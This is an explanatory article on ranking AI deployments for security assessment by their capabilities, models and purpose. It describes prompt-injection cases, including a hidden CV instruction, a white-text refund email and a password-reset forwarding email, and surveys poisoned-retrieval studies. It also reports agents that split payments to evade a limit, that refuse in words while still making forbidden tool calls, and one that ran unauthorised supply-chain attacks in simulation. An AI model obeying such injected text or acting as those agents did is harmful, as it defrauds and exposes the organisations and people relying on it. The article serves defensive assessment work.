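# Classifying AI deployments by architecture and capability for security assessment, and deciding when to reclassify them

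## What exactly is being classified, and what does a security assessment examine?

Organisations that run AI systems have to decide how thoroughly to check each one for security weaknesses. A single company may use the same large language model (a network trained on text to produce more text) for a chatbot that drafts text, a search assistant that answers from internal documents and a program that pays refunds. One way to decide is to classify each system by its architecture, meaning its parts and how they connect, and its capability, meaning what it can read, remember, reach and do. The class then determines how much security work the system gets. The organisation also has to decide when to assess a system again after something has changed. Both decisions also arise with ordinary software, but they are harder with AI systems because an AI system's behaviour depends on the text it takes in,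 some of which is written by strangers.

### Model, system and deployment

The thing to classify is the deployment, which is one system as configured in one place, with its instructions, data sources, tools, permissions, users and hosting. A system is a model plus the software that feeds it input and does something with its output. A model is the trained network, which is a very large set of numbers (the weights, or parameters) and the specification for computing with them. If a furniture shop and a hospital buy the same assistant, they share a model and a product but run two deployments, and only the hospital's can open patient records.

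Standards and law distinguish less clearly between models and systems. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", many of which described a model only as part of a system. Most of the official wording comes from the OECD. In 2019 the OECD defined a model as a representation of the outside world, with a separate "operational logic" that turned inputs into decisions. It merged the two in 2022. By 2024 it was describing a model in five different ways within one document, including as a component, a representation and any function from inputs to outputs.

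An unclear boundary between model and system matters less for the OECD's definitions, which are not binding. It matters more under the EU's AI Act, which places one set of duties on providers of general-purpose models and another on providers of high-risk systems. A recital to the Act explains that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. But the term "AI model" still has no clear definition, so a firm that modifies one may not know whether it has taken on a provider's duties.

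Criminal liability can also depend on the distinction between a model and what developers build around it. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app running on another company's model, of producing obscene material for profit. They argued that the model was inherently able to produce explicit output. The court looked at how they had altered the model's instructions, weakened its safety constraints and built an interface that drew out such conversations.

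Sun and colleagues propose counting only trained parameters and their architecture as part of the model. This includes a small add-on of extra trained weights, but excludes the developer's standing instructions, the documents the system searches and the setting that controls randomness. Filters are harder to classify, because some are themselves trained networks. For an organisation that rents its model, almost everything it can change is therefore part of the system. Vendors do not label their products so strictly. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and "system cards" from GPT-4 onward, while Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes product-level safety filtering. A buyer who records only the model's name may be referring to a model bundled with other parts of a system.

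### One request, with parts added

Suppose an employee of the furniture shop asks an assistant: "Can Mrs Okafor still return her sofa?"

In a plain chatbot, the software joins the employee's question to the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and sends both to the model as one text. The model generates a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the software displays it. Only the developer and the employee wrote the input. The reply can only be general because the input contains nothing about this shop or this customer. The only effect of the reply is that somebody reads it.

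Adding retrieval means the software searches the shop's policy documents and pastes the best passages into the input before the model answers, so the reply can cite the shop's 30-day rule. Anyone who can edit those documents can then write part of the input, and if the search extends to the web, so can anyone who can publish a page. The reply may also disclose a document that the employee had no right to open.

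A connector links the deployment to another service, here the customer database and the shop's mailbox. Mrs Okafor's order, address and emails can now enter the input. The mailbox is an awkward source because it holds private messages but also accepts email from any stranger who knows the address. The connector uses an account, and that account's permissions determine how much data a single request could retrieve.

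Many connectors and tools attach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic announced in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) to replace the separate links developers wrote for each data source. A foundation under the Linux Foundation now manages the standard. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of its software development kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026.

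With persistent memory, the deployment stores information in one session and uses it in later ones. For example, it might save a note that the manager lets loyal customers return goods late. That note becomes part of the input in a later session, whether it came from the manager or from a line in somebody's email. One conversation can therefore affect another, possibly a colleague's if they share the memory.

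The last component is a tool that pays refunds. The model writes a structured request with the tool's name, the order and the amount. The software runs the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues. This is action-taking, which means changing something outside the conversation, because money has left the shop's account. Sun and colleagues argue that the capacity to act belongs to the system, not the model. The example supports this, since the model only produced text and the software around it could have refused the request or held it for a manager's approval. If the model also chooses its own sequence of steps (look up the order, check the policy, pay, write to the customer), the deployment is an agent.

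A deployment's capability profile is a list of which of these things it can do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from six national cyber agencies, names much the same parts and says that each one gives attackers another way in.

### Prompt injection

Mrs Okafor's emails raise the problem of prompt injection, which ordinary software does not have in this form. The term dates from 2022 and means getting a model to act on instructions that the developer never intended it to act on. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types an order to disregard the system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who may have no access to the deployment plants instructions in content that it will later take in, and the model treats those instructions as if the user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*,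 a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve them for interview, and the model does so.

The comparison in his title is with SQL injection, a much older attack. Someone types database commands into a form field, such as the box for a name, and a carelessly written program passes them to the database, which runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the values separate so that the database can never run a value as a command.

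A language model has no such separation. The system prompt, the question, the retrieved passages and the emails reach it as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts each next token from those before. A label reading "the following is only data" is more tokens in the same sequence. Developers can train a model to give priority to the right instructions, mark outside content, or run a detector over it. David C grants that such measures lower the odds of a successful attack, though he is wary of filters for known phrases because an attacker can keep rewording. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, as SQL injection does. A newer model can lower the odds of a successful attack without refuting his argument, which rests on how models process text.

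The effect of an injected instruction depends on the parts around the model. Suppose a stranger emails the furniture shop an instruction to issue a full refund, hidden in white text. An assistant that can only read the mailbox might give the employee a wrong answer, but the assistant with the refund tool might issue the refund.

### The confused deputy and least privilege

Security engineers call a trusted program a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer rights manages to misuse it. The stranger cannot pay refunds, so they use the assistant, which can. This kind of misuse can also happen without hidden text. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives a software-update agent write access across its computers' file systems. An insider from outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall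 logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it.

Programmers can fix a conventional confused deputy vulnerability, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that an attack will sometimes succeed and to work out the damage it could do, which he equates with whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. If an organisation cannot tolerate that damage, he suggests that the job may not suit a language model.

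The usual way to limit the damage is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the rights its job needs. A calendar bot, for example, should see only the meetings of the person asking. David C also passes on a stricter rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model is processing text from someone, its rights should drop to that person's. The furniture shop's assistant would then lose the refund tool whenever its input included a customer's email, because customers can't issue their own refunds. This would be less convenient, but ordinary software outside the model can enforce the limit, and an assessor can inspect that software in a way that nobody can yet inspect whether a model will follow instructions.

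### What an assessment consists of

A security assessment examines more than permissions. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk*, part of a guide from the US research organisation, lists six places where high-risk AI systems tend to fail: the data and retrieval paths, the tools and code execution, the "glue code" that passes text between the parts, access and identity, hosting, and the handling of outputs. RAND adds that most real failures start in the glue code. It gives no figures for this, so the claim is expert judgement, but the list is a useful summary of what an assessor examines.

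Assessment depth here means the amount of examination an assessor does, and it combines two settings, level and coverage, from the US standards agency NIST. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* divides the work into examining, interviewing and testing, each at a basic, focused or comprehensive level. For a document, the basic level is a read-through for required content and obvious errors, and the comprehensive level is a detailed analysis of whether it is correct, complete and consistent. Coverage is how many documents, people or mechanisms the assessor samples. The worked cases accompany an old revision of NIST's catalogue of security controls, but NIST has kept both settings in later procedures for outside organisations that hold sensitive government information.

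The assessment work that takes the least effort is a desk review of the AI deployment, in which the assessor reads the documentation, talks to the owner and draws up the capability profile. A reasonable guess is that this takes a few hours for a simple chatbot whose owner knows it well.

A threat model takes a little longer and needs more people. It is a structured attempt to work out how someone could attack the deployment. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* reduces it to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good job. Thoughtworks' *Agile Threat Modelling* allows 60 to 90 minutes for a whiteboard session and favors many short sessions over one exhaustive one. At the furniture shop, that should be long enough for someone to ask what happens when a customer's email contains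 an instruction.

Next, a configuration and permission review checks whether the deployment matches its documentation. MHCLG's *How to arrange and manage penetration tests*, an internal manual of the UK housing ministry, includes firewall rules, access lists, cloud settings and code among the things to review. For an AI deployment, the review also covers which account each connector uses, which tools run without a person's approval, who can write to the documents the system searches, and what the system keeps in memory. The review takes longer when there are more connections, so a deployment with two connectors might need a day and one with twenty much longer.

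Adversarial testing, in which people deliberately attack the deployment, sharply increases the effort an assessment takes. A penetration test looks for weaknesses, while a red-team exercise also tests whether the defenders notice the attack. At CMS (2023), the US agency for Medicare and Medicaid, the red team acts as an intruder who is already inside and works for about a month, starting stealthily and gradually becoming easier to detect. MHCLG wants a penetration test at least every 12 months and three months' notice to arrange one. Those figures are for conventional software. For AI red teaming, CodeSecure's *AI red teaming methodology for enterprise LLMs* gives two to four weeks, with two for a single feature, but this is a vendor's own estimate and deserves little weight. The system's owners then have to fix what the tests find, and CMS allows them 15 days for a critical finding and 30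 for a high one.

Ready-made tests for an AI deployment are also hard to buy. In a Singapore pilot that began in February 2025 (AI Verify Foundation, *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*), outside firms tested applications that were live or about to go live, and they had to test the whole application, not just the underlying model. The AI Verify Foundation reports that nobody had the right test data ready, so people had to create it for each case, and that testers of agents had to check intermediate steps as well as final outputs. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, many buyers struggle to tell vendors who can test a real system's behaviour from those who only run a packaged set of jailbreak prompts (inputs written to make a model break its own rules). A packaged set can reveal something about the model, but it is unlikely to reveal that the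 refund tool acts on instructions that arrive in the mailbox.

Monitoring, unlike the rest, continues for as long as the deployment runs, and somebody has to read the logs throughout. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially the model's full input and output along with every tool call. Attackers usually need several attempts to make an injection work, so a run of failed tool calls can be an early sign of one.

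An organisation with 200 deployments could hold a 90-minute threat-modelling session for each in 300 hours of meetings. A three-week adversarial test of each would take one team 600 weeks, or more than eleven years, and most of the deployments would have changed long before the team reached them.

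## Why should assessment depth follow capabilities, and when does the model still matter?

An organisation that cannot test all 200 of its deployments in depth has to choose which ones to test that way. The argument for choosing by capability is that an attack succeeds only if text the attacker controls reaches the model and the model's output then causes something the attacker wants, such as a refund, a copy of the customer list or a deleted file. An attacker who can influence only a few sentences on an employee's screen has usually gained very little.

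### A way in and an effect

An attacker's way in and the effect of an attack are both properties of the deployment. The furniture shop's developers, not the company that trained the model, decide whether the shop's assistant reads the mailbox and whether it can pay refunds. The shop's refund agent would give a stranger both a way in and a payout. A chatbot that uses the same model to draft product descriptions would give neither, so a three-week adversarial test of it would be mostly wasted.

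A rough product makes the argument easier to check:

expected yearly loss = N × q × L

Here N is the number of hostile texts that reach the model in a year, q is the share of them that the model obeys, and L is the average loss when it obeys. The formula is only an illustration, since nobody can measure all three and attackers repeat whatever works, but it shows why assessors should examine capabilities first. A developer can bring N or L to zero, or close to it, by removing a connector or a tool, and the product N × q × L is then close to zero whatever the model. The model mainly affects q, which nobody yet knows how to bring to zero.

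RAND argues more broadly, again without giving data, that two systems with similar abilities can attract different attacks, fail in different ways and need different safeguards, because risk also depends on how developers built a system, what it connects to and how it interacts with the world. The blog essay *FAFO* adds a practical reason for looking at whole systems, since developers swap and update models like any other software component. A measurement of the model alone may soon be out of date, and even while it is current it leaves out everything around the model that could reduce or magnify the risk.

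### Two rules about combinations

An assessment should consider capabilities together as well as individually, because some are harmless until they are combined with others. Two short rules identify risky combinations. In June 2025, Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent with three particular features. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, builds on Willison's rule and on a similarly named policy for the Chromium browser.

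| | Lethal trifecta (Willison) | Rule of Two (Meta) |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Exposure to untrusted content | Processing untrustworthy inputs |
| What the agent can reach | Private data | Sensitive systems or private data |
| Effect | External communication that could carry the data away | Changing state or communicating externally |
| Scope | All the tools a user has combined | One session |
| If all three are present | Avoid the combination | Require human approval or another reliable check |

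Willison's own example needs only an email account. An attacker emails the assistant, saying that its owner wants his password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted. The account gives the assistant private data, exposes it to hostile text and lets it send data out. Developers easily overlook ways to send data out, because any tool that can make a web request can do it, even if the tool only loads an image or offers the user a link to click. Willison lists more than a dozen products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023, in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. These fixes changed the deployment, which is some evidence that the deployment was the part the vendors could control.

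Meta's Rule of Two covers more than data theft. For example, it covers paying a refund to a stranger, which changes state in a sensitive system but falls outside the trifecta because it steals no data. Meta also applies its limit to a session, meaning a run that starts with a fresh input, so a deployment may hold all three capabilities if it never uses them together. An agent might browse the web first and then open internal systems with its outside communication switched off.

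In another of Meta's examples, a travel assistant searches the web and holds the traveller's private details. A person confirms every booking, and the assistant may open only addresses that trusted sources returned, not ones it composes. Meta's internal coding agent, by contrast, can change production systems without human approval, but a filter admits only material from known authors.

Both rules are easy to remember and apply, but they oversimplify. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram of Meta's rule that labels any two properties "Safe" and all three "Danger". "Safe" is too strong, because an agent that reads web pages and can post on the shop's public site could follow a hidden instruction to publish a scam link, even if it holds no private data. Meta's text gives the rule a narrower aim than the diagram implies. The rule addresses only the worst results of prompt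 injection and leaves misinformation, excessive privileges and the agent's own mistakes to other measures.

It can also be hard to tell which inputs are "untrustworthy". Meta suggests that an email assistant could accept messages only from trusted senders, such as close friends, but a friend can forward a stranger's text or lose control of an account. Human approval can fail too because, as Meta concedes, people click through warnings. Meta also expects that some background tasks, where approval would be disruptive or ineffective, will be hard to fit into the rule.

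The more serious problem for rationing assessments is that the rules may not separate deployments very well. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, observes that agents in businesses often already meet all three of Willison's conditions. If 60 of an organisation's 200 deployments meet them, the rule doesn't help decide which of the 60 to test first. It also counts both one customer's address and a million medical records simply as private data.

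Neither rule distinguishes between models. But Meta's applies only until systems can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, so a good enough model or detector would make it unnecessary. Willison is sceptical of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security.

### The same model in different surroundings

Consistent with this argument, researchers see a difference when they keep the model fixed and change the deployment around it. The deployment determines what the model's output can cause and, more surprisingly, also changes how often the model refuses harmful requests.

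In an early study, Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests, complied with them far more often when operating a web browser than in chat. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that harmful requests succeeded 12% of the time in chat, 74% when the model operated a browser and the user simply asked, and 100% when the researchers combined several attacks.

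In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which part of the agent was responsible. They gave GPT-4o ten harmful requests, three times each. It refused all 30 outright as a plain chatbot. As a web agent, it refused 16 outright, never objected in the other 14, and completed the harmful task in 10.

They then rebuilt the agent piece by piece. Refusals fell from 30 to 28 when the user's goal was copied into the system prompt, to 22 when the model also chose its actions one step at a time, and to 16 when a running record of pages seen and actions taken was added. Planning all the steps in advance reduced refusals less than choosing them one by one, which gives some support to schemes such as NVIDIA's that grade autonomy separately from the risk of the tools. With only ten distinct requests, the drop of 2 could easily be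 noise, but the total drop from 30 to 16 probably is not.

Most of the tests used imitation websites. When Chiang and colleagues switched to real ones, outright refusals fell to 3 of 30, but the agent completed only one harmful task because it could not cope with the more complicated pages. That failure reflected the limited ability of a 2024 model, and it would be unwise to rely on it now.

Later work has examined the internals of models to look for a cause. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the same harmful requests in two formats. The model refused 58% of them in the chatbot format and 3% in the agent format, which added a role description, instructions for using tools and a specification of each tool.

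To find the component responsible, the researchers measured how well the model's internal activity separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.927 for the chatbot and 0.740 for the full agent, and most of the drop occurred when the tool specifications were added. Rewriting the specifications as plain text instead of the usual structured format raised the score to 0.885. Keeping the format but replacing the words with nonsense raised it only to 0.776. The format seems to matter more than the content, perhaps because models learn in training to associate it with taking action. Two other small models showed a similar pattern.

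Other comparisons agree on the direction but are less well controlled than they first appear. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched versions with and without tools. Across five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the matched version with tools. But only the versions with tools named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the deployment. The model with the 10% figure, Command R 7B, used a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

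Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, told two open-weight models that no transfer could exceed $1,000 and that they must not split payments to get around the limit. With a payment tool, Llama 3.1 70B attempted or made a forbidden transfer in up to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed. In one case it paid $2,000 as two transfers of $1,000. The comparison chatbot could not make transfers, so its zero forbidden transfers follow from the design. The experiment does show that a model that states a rule correctly in text may break it when it has a tool.

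Within a single run, a model can refuse a request in words and still make the forbidden tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models mock tools and a series of jailbreak requests. Even when the system prompt stressed safety, they recorded 219 such cases, all of which an assessor reading only the replies would have passed.

The system around a model can also make it safer. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes agents running GPT-4o and GPT-5 that never refused harmful tasks in their basic form. With a separate safety-reasoning step and an explicit option to refuse, they refused over 90% of harmful tasks and still completed at least 93% of harmless ones. An agent's developer can therefore change q considerably without changing the model.

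Most of these experiments involve a user who asks for something harmful, whereas the two combination rules address a stranger who hides an instruction in a document. Anthropic tested its own model, Claude Opus 4.6, against this second kind of attack, called prompt injection, and VentureBeat reported the results in 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A buyer who knew only that a product ran Claude Opus 4.6 could not have told which of these figures applied.

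### The same surroundings with a different model

Some of the same experiments also support the opposite view. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma et al., 2026) tested 11 models that accept images as well as text, with and without tools for inspecting the images. Tools made every model worse at refusing harmful requests, by 5.7 percentage points on average. The differences between models were far larger, with failure rates without tools ranging from 13.6% to 66.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 with tools failed to refuse less often (18.1%) than Qwen3-VL did without them (28.5%). The choice of model clearly affected refusal more than the tools did, but the study did not measure damage, because the tools could not send or delete anything, or make payments, outside the test.

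A striking example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way to break in, and expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that each model started on a machine with network access but no login details, and had to obtain the research division administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

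The test favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and some standard Windows protections were off. A setup error also let the models reach internal services they should have had to break into first. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But none of this explains the difference between the models, since Sol never succeeded.

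The gap between models also appears in other tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used a different set of hacking challenges. At the easy level, Sol's success rate was 14% and GPT-6 Astra's was 63%. At the hard level, the rates were 17% and 39%. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. Earlier in 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, while the next best model completed 16.

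This is a problem for a classification that relies on permissions alone. Suppose the furniture shop has an agent that can run code on one server. Its capability profile lists that server, and the assessor estimates L from what is on it. That estimate is valid only if the agent can't get beyond the server. If an attacker hijacks the agent and its model can find new ways through a company network, the loss could extend to systems the profile doesn't list. Two deployments with identical permissions would then need different classes if only one had such a model. The NCSC's advice is consistent with this. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the agency told organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, which includes analyses of systems that nobody has changed since.

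A strong model may cause harm without an attacker. In simulations that AISI reported in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The product N × q × L omits this risk because N counts only hostile texts.

In every one of these tests, though, AISI gave the model a machine, a network connection and many hours of running time. Neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol could have reached the administrator's password from a chatbot that can only display text. A user could carry out the attack by hand on the chatbot's advice, but that user could get the same advice from any other copy of the model. Model ability therefore matters most for those of an organisation's own deployments that can already run code or reach a network, and a capability-based ranking would place these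 near the top anyway.

Models also differ in how well they resist prompt injection, and newer ones have improved. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 matches or outperforms Opus 4.8 across its agent safety tests, with the largest gains in resisting injection. The Decoder reports that on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. In 129 browser scenarios, they never succeeded against Opus 5.

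Moving from 5.5% to 2.0% cuts q by nearly two-thirds, but that large improvement can't replace a limit on capabilities. Removing the refund tool cuts the loss from fraudulent refunds to almost nothing. Benchmark results also don't carry over perfectly to particular deployments. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 2.8% on the Gray Swan test. The security vendor Reco planted a fake routing note in a sales record that an agent running Fable 5 would read. The system prompt told the model never to follow instructions found in records, but the model followed this one and looked up another company's deals. This is one demonstration by a company with products to sell, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen, only that a good score doesn't rule them out.

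Differences between models can be hard to interpret. With a neutral system prompt, Cartagena and Teixeira found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden tool calls in 80% of runs, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Much of the gap arose because Claude often used no tools. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Changing the system prompt alone moved GPT-5.2's rate between 16% and 73%, a range almost as wide as the gap between the best and worst models under the neutral prompt.

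Changing the model can also raise some risks while lowering others, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer or riskier overall. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to extract forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. An organisation that replaced Sol with Astra would probably have an agent that was harder for users to misuse but could do far more damage if somebody succeeded.

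### Starting from purpose and data

Some people would start with the deployment's purpose rather than its capabilities or model. The EU's AI Act does this for its high-risk category, which covers uses such as filtering job applications, marking exams and judging creditworthiness. It exempts some systems that do only a narrow procedural task in these fields. A system that ranks job applicants can be high-risk whether it runs on a large language model or a much simpler one, even if it has no connectors.

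The best argument for this approach is that a deployment can do serious harm with hardly any capabilities. In the previous section's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction. The model sends nothing, deletes nothing and may have no tools. Under the Rule of Two it has at most two of the three properties, so Meta's diagram would label it safe. But a better candidate could lose the job because of the hidden instruction, since the recruiter acts on the score. A list of technical permissions misses this effect because it leaves out the recruiter. The model could also score people unfairly with no attacker involved, and a security assessment is not designed to catch that.

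Data sensitivity arguably should affect assessment depth too. Both combination rules depend on whether private data is present, but neither accounts for how harmful its loss would be. A hospital's assistant and the furniture shop's assistant might have identical connectors, but the hospital's should be tested first.

A little evidence also suggests that models' behaviour varies with the field of use. The six models Cartagena and Teixeira tested avoided forbidden tool calls in 56% of employment scenarios on average, but in only 20% of educational ones and 21% of those about computer infrastructure. However, each field had its own tools and forbidden actions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the purpose from that of the tools.

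A deployment's purpose is a poor guide to how an attacker would get in. The Act does not list an assistant that writes marketing copy as high-risk. If that assistant reads a public mailbox and can run code on the company's web server, however, it needs far more security testing than a hiring tool that works offline on forms the company wrote. The documented purpose also tends to stay the same as people add connectors, so "marketing assistant" would still be an accurate description after the assistant gained access to the server.

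### Which consideration should decide what

Sorting deployments by model would be too coarse to set testing priorities, even if only the model mattered. An organisation with 200 deployments may well rent only three or four models, so it would have three or four large groups and no basis for choosing which deployments in each to test first. Sorting by capability divides the same 200 into much smaller groups. It also helps the assessor choose tests. For example, the assessor might send a hostile email to a deployment with a mailbox, or ask for money from one with a refund tool.

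It therefore makes sense for the capability profile to set the minimum depth of assessment, and for purpose and data to raise it. The hiring tool with no connectors would get more than a desk review because of how people use its scores. The extra work might cover hidden text in CVs and the fairness of the scores, but it wouldn't need to include a month of red teaming. Any legal duties attached to a purpose apply whatever the capabilities.

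The model can also justify a deeper assessment, chiefly when the deployment runs code or can reach a network. In those cases, an assessor should consider what the model could break into as well as what its account is permitted to access. A good prompt-injection score is a weaker reason for a shallower assessment, because it averages results over someone else's test cases, and an attacker needs only one success in the actual deployment. An assessor might reasonably use the score to choose which of two similar agents to test first.

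The organisation therefore needs to record each deployment's model name and exact version alongside its connectors, tools, data and purpose. If the shop's record shows that 40 deployments use a certain model and 6 of them can run code, the security team can start with those 6 when someone publishes a result like AISI's or the vendor replaces the model.

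## What do retrieval and connectors add to the risk?

Retrieval and connectors let a deployment read more. Both can bring in text that outsiders wrote, which raises N in the rough formula N × q × L, and both can expose private material to the model, which raises L. A deployment that has only these features still needs a security review, even though neither takes actions such as paying refunds or deleting files.

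### How a document reaches the model

To prepare for retrieval, software cuts the documents into passages, often a paragraph each, and indexes them before anyone asks a question. When a question arrives, a program called a retriever scores the passages against it and picks the best few. A keyword retriever looks for words that the passage and the question share. A dense retriever converts both into lists of numbers, so that similar meanings get similar numbers, and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

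An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write the last step as

r = G(i ⊕ D_k ⊕ q)

Here q is the question, D_k is the set of k chosen passages, i is the developer's instruction, ⊕ joins these into one text, G is the model and r is its reply. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation. The retriever scores passages only for relevance. This basic path doesn't check whether a passage is true, who wrote it or whether the person asking may read it, so developers have to add those checks.

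### Poisoned documents

An attacker who can add a document to the store can hide an instruction in it (indirect prompt injection) or write something false. For example, they might add a page to the furniture shop's policy folder that gives the return period as 90 days. A filter that looks for commands would not flag it.

Very few false documents may be enough to make a model that uses retrieval give a wrong answer. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested 100 questions from each of two public question sets, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, whose document collections run to millions of passages. They planted passages supporting a chosen wrong answer to each question, then gave the small model Llama 3 8B the five passages that scored best. With one planted passage per question, the wrong answer appeared in 60 of 100 replies on HotpotQA and 64 on Natural Questions. With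 five, it appeared in 96 and 92. In 91 of those 92 Natural Questions cases, at least one of the planted passages was enough to reproduce the wrong answer when it was the only one kept. A model with 70 billion parameters did little better on HotpotQA, with 57 wrong answers from one planted passage and 95 from five.

These counts are somewhat too high because they include replies that mention the wrong answer only to reject it. On HotpotQA, 17 replies contained the wrong answer before any poisoning. When a second model judged whether each reply endorsed the wrong answer, the one-passage figures fell to 35 and 42, still more than a third of the questions, with only one poisoned passage per question among millions. The attack also depends on knowing the questions in advance, which is easy for "How long do I have to return a sofa?" and much harder for an unusual query.

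*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports higher success rates, between 61% and 91%, with one planted document per question. Each document said the old answer had been correct until some invented event overturned it, and cited invented support from several authorities. But the collections were much smaller. Success was highest on Natural Questions, where the store held about 120 genuine passages, and lowest on MS MARCO, where it held 9,139. The question sets differ in other ways too, but a planted document has little competition among 120 passages, so these rates probably overstate the danger to a large store. A small firm's policy folder might well be that small, though.

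Simple defences did badly in Dahal and Xiong's tests. A detector that looked for unusual retrieval scores caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA when there was one planted passage. It caught none of the 96 when there were five, because planted passages then made up most of the set it was comparing. Instructing the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised its endorsement of the wrong answer from 35% to 61%. A pipeline that filtered suspicious passages and resolved conflicts between sources cut endorsement to 11%, but the researchers could not establish whether it still answered ordinary questions well. An assessor should not count a system prompt's warning about bad documents as a defence unless it has been tested.

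### Who can write to the source

If one passage can be enough, the assessor needs to know who can write one. The size of the store is less important.

An attacker needs an insider or a stolen account to plant text in a curated internal source, such as a policy folder that three managers maintain, but needs only the address to plant it in a shared mailbox like the furniture shop's. Anyone can publish a page on the open web, although the deployment will read it only if it ranks well for the question. A deployment that reads only the web can still give a wrong answer or follow a hostile instruction, but it has less to leak than one that reads the mailbox, because the web contains none of the organisation's private data.

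A source's name can be misleading. The delivery-notes field in the furniture shop's customer database contains whatever customers typed at the checkout, even though the database sounds curated. A company wiki that 3,000 employees and contractors can edit is much less curated than the policy folder, though both are called "internal".

Limiting who may read a document does not prevent attacks through planted instructions. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that an attacker without high privileges can plant instructions in a low-classification document, which the software will then retrieve without breaking any access rule. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that planted text can affect many queries and sessions. For example, a false page in the policy folder may mislead every employee who asks about returns until somebody removes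 it.

### Documents shown to the wrong people

Over-sharing can happen without an attacker. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of an agent that returns text from a restricted salary file because the retrieval software never compared the user's permissions with the file's access list. The file server would have denied that user access. But the indexing software typically reads files through an account with broad access and copies their text into an index, and it does not always copy the access lists too.

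The software should check permission before a retrieved passage enters the model's input. If it retrieves a salary file and the system prompt tells the model to keep it secret, the salaries are already in the input, and a persistent user or an injected instruction may get them out. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in companies, calls for deciding at each retrieval whether this user or agent may use this document for this purpose, and recording the reason.

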